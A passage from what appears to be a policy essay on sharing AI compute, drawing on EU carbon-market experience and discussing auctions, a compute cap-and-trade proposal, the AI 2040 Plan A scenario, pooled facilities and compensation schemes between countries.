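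EU governments set the first totals for carbon allowances before they had good records of emissions. When the first audited figures came out in spring 2006, they showed that companies had more allowances than they needed, and the price fell by more than half within weeks. By late 2007 an allowance was worth almost nothing, since companies generally couldn't save it for the next period. A compute limit based on today's estimates could be set too high for the same reason.

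Power companies also made large profits from allowances they had received free. A company that burned coal used up allowances it could have sold, so it counted their market price as a cost. Suppose an allowance for one tonne sold for €20 and a coal plant emitted 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The company would want €18 more per megawatt-hour, although it had paid nothing for the allowances. The economists Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60 to 100 percent of the allowance price.

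Since 2013 power companies have had to buy most of their allowances at auction, with exceptions for some poorer member states. Customers still pay for carbon in their bills, but governments now collect the money from the allowances. Auctions don't remove every windfall, because owners of nuclear plants need no allowances but still benefit when coal plants' carbon costs push up the price of electricity.

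Factories that compete with foreign producers still get many allowances free, because governments fear that production would otherwise move abroad. Since 2013 the European Union has calculated the number of free allowances from a benchmark, a standard amount of emissions per tonne of product. It based the first benchmarks on the most efficient tenth of plants. For clinker, the main ingredient of cement, the benchmark was about 0.77 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. Two plants that each made a million tonnes of clinker would each start with about 770,000 allowances, even if one emitted 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other 900,000.

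Under a benchmark, companies no longer get more allowances for having emitted more per unit of output, but their allocation still depends on past output. In the EU carbon market, from 2013, a plant lost half its free allowances if its output fell below half its historical level. Frédéric Branger and colleagues found in 2015 that cement companies had kept output at some plants just high enough to avoid this. AI companies under a similar rule might run useless work on old chips to keep their allocations.

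From 2013, the Union also set aside 5 percent of allowances for new entrants. A new factory could claim free allowances from this reserve under the same benchmarks as its older competitors, instead of buying allowances from them. A similar rule would have left the two Icelandic fishermen much better off.

### Auctioning compute

An auction sells the right to run chips to the highest bidders, so nobody can calculate the shares in advance. American companies would probably buy most of the permits at first. New and established companies would pay the same price for permits, and established companies would have no free quota to withhold from rivals. The auctioneer could limit each bidder's share to stop the richest company from buying everything. In the carbon market for power plants in the northeastern United States, no bidder can buy more than 25 percent of the allowances in an auction.

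Within one country, the main opponents of an auction would be the companies that expected free quotas. In an auction between countries, governments would also have to agree on who owns it. Sharing the revenue in proportion to population would have nearly the same effect as giving everyone equal permits and letting them trade. Congress would be unlikely to accept this, because most of the revenue, $100 billion or more a year, would go abroad. China would object to a sale in which American companies could outbid its own.

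Officials could easily keep a register of permits, but inspectors would still have to check the register against the chips. The number of dangerous developers would depend on who was allowed to bid. An open auction might admit any wealthy state or investor that wanted its own frontier project, but a government could require bidders to pass a security inspection.

### Cap-and-trade for AI

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit system for AI companies. They want it to reduce energy use and let smaller companies earn money by being efficient. Their annual power cap covers inference (running finished models for users) but not training, because they think a general cap would harm research. The rules apply to companies that use more than a set number of FLOP.

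Each company gets free allowances under the formula

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ.

Here Oᵢ is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure as the number of FLOP it uses, and B is the benchmark for power per FLOP. The assistance factor Cᵢ can raise the allocation for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules. A company that needs Eᵢ units of power per FLOP can perform Aᵢ / Eᵢ FLOP before it has to buy more allowances.

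Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computation. Both get 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80, so it can sell 20 or save them for later years. The other needs 120 and has to buy 20. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances for every company because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn customers away. They also reject grandfathering because it gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology.

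They also prove that companies would compute less, in a simple model where a company that performs x FLOP gets a benefit of −x^(−k). This benefit rises with x, but ever more slowly, at a rate set by k. If each FLOP costs a, the best choice is (k / a)^(1/(k+1)). With a permit price of b per FLOP, it becomes

x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

For k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, x* falls from 10 to about 7.1. The company's free allocation does not appear in the formula, so it affects the company's wealth but not how much it computes.

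That allocation is fixed in the proof, but under the proposal it depends on the number of FLOP a company uses. If a company performs one more FLOP this year, it can expect more allowances later. For a company of exactly benchmark efficiency with an assistance factor of 1, the extra allowances would cover one FLOP. The future gain would then cancel most of the permit price, and the company would have little reason to compute less. The total number of allowances would also grow with the industry unless the regulator tightened the benchmark fast enough. The rule would work better as an efficiency standard than as a limit on compute.

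The larger safety problem is that the proposal leaves training unlimited. A company could sell spare inference allowances and spend the money on a bigger training run. Bornstein and Bedi want smaller companies to become stronger competitors, so if the proposal worked, it would probably increase the number of capable developers. Inspectors would also have to distinguish inference from training, although both can run on the same chips. Large, inefficient companies would be most likely to refuse to take part, because they would have to pay smaller rivals.

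Negotiators of a safety treaty might prefer a benchmark based on useful output, such as a fixed amount of compute per patient diagnosed or customer served. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that regulators can estimate the compute in a training run beforehand and verify it afterwards. But useful AI work has no common unit comparable to a tonne of cement clinker. If regulators counted words, companies could get a larger compute allowance by making answers longer.

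### Letting others catch up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* avoids cutting anyone's compute by letting the total grow and restraining algorithms instead. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040, which gives dozens of companies around the world time to reach the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists spreading comparable capabilities across several countries as one of the plan's four principles.

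According to Forethought, world compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Between the start of the deal and 2040, the United States' share falls from 80 to 35 percent, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and the rest of the world's from 12 to 45 percent. Because the total grows so much, the United States still ends up with over 4,000 times as much compute as before, and China with 25,000 times as much. This is a catch-up allowance in that latecomers may grow faster, but no one has to switch anything off.

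Forethought objects that all this compute would make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that began in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as it would be without the build-up, and one that began in 2040 would be about 600 times as fast. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one. Forethought would rather pause chip production first and let algorithms improve slowly.

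Under the plan, each side would be able to destroy the other's data centres. American ones would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. But each country would also keep some chips in safe storage, in the historical proportions of 80, 8 and 12. If both sides destroyed the exposed chips, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from less than 2 to 1 to the historical 10 to 1. This prospect would give China a strong reason not to punish an American violation.

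The plan also leaves some worldwide totals undivided, so someone would have to decide who gets them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, notes that the plan allows only 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer AI that keeps no record of conversations, and 100 million for a weaker form of privacy. Its main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments beyond bargaining and threats. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the current situation, and invited better suggestions.

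The United States would probably refuse, as Friedman argued, because the plan would give up most of its lead. Anthropic argues that democracies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, and Forethought would prefer a version that better preserves the present balance. In *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi doubts that any American government could offer China equality without getting a lot in return, but notes that deals often look impossible until there is enough pressure to make them.

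Verification would also be hard because, according to Forethought, inspectors would have to catch a secret intelligence explosion within days, or it might be over before anyone could respond. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithmic progress continue more slowly. This would leave less compute for a sudden race, but governments would again have to divide a limited supply.

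### Pooling compute

Holders of small quotas could complete large computations much sooner by combining their chips. The European Union and the rest of the world have 12 percent of the compute in the October 2025 figures, or 1.2 million chips under the common ceiling. If 190 countries split these chips equally, each would have about 6,300 and need more than 12 years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. A single facility with all 1.2 million could do it in about 24 days.

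Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint frontier project for "bridge powers", their term for countries other than the United States and China. They cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Smaller pools of compute already exist. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the European supercomputing programme EuroHPC and the US National AI Research Resource as shared public compute. In EuroHPC, the European Union's share of a machine's time depends on how much of the cost the Union paid.

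Members would still have to divide the machine's time. Garrido-Merchán draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. One principle she identified is that what members take should match what they contribute. Rich countries could contribute money and chips, and poorer ones electricity, land or their unused quotas.

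ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is another model. The European Union pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay about 9 percent each, mostly by supplying parts. All of them get access to the technology. This shows that rivals can share a large machine, but ITER is many years late, partly because so many countries make its components.

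A joint AI laboratory would be harder to share because a stolen model is immediately useful. Members would worry that the host could seize the building or cut off its power. The United States could refuse export licences for the chips if it didn't want a new rival, and China might object to a project full of American allies. Inspectors would have an easier job because they could watch one large site instead of dozens of small ones. The pool would add one developer at the frontier, where separate quotas might add none, but equal shares could eventually add many more.

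### Payment and guaranteed access

An agreement could also leave the chips where they are and compensate the countries that have fewer. One version would charge each country for every chip it has above an equal share and pay countries for every chip they fall short. At $50 a day per chip, the United States would pay $128 billion a year, the same as in the trading example. Rich countries have put only about $5 billion into the Multilateral Fund for ozone since 1991, so actual payments would probably be much smaller.

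Inspectors could verify the payments easily, and the number of frontier developers would not have to grow. American taxpayers or AI companies would object to the cost, and China probably couldn't be bought off. Poorer countries might accept, but they would want protection against a future Congress that stopped paying. To provide it, companies could pay the charge directly to an international fund as a condition of running their chips.

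Guaranteed access would give countries computing time instead of money. Incumbents might have to reserve 10 percent of their inference capacity and sell it at cost to public services in countries with small quotas. Inspectors could check how much time those countries received, but would find it harder to check whether an American company was giving them its best models. The supplier could also stop the service in a dispute, as the United States eventually did with fuel for India's Tarapur power station.

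The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that partly protects countries from losing their nuclear fuel supply. It holds about enough to fill one large power reactor. A country that follows the agency's safeguards can buy from the reserve if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An AI version would need spare chips and copies of good models in a place the supplier didn't control. Companies would fear theft of their models, and their governments would lose the power to cut a country off. A reserve of older models would be easier to agree on, and could still keep a hospital's AI service running during a dispute.
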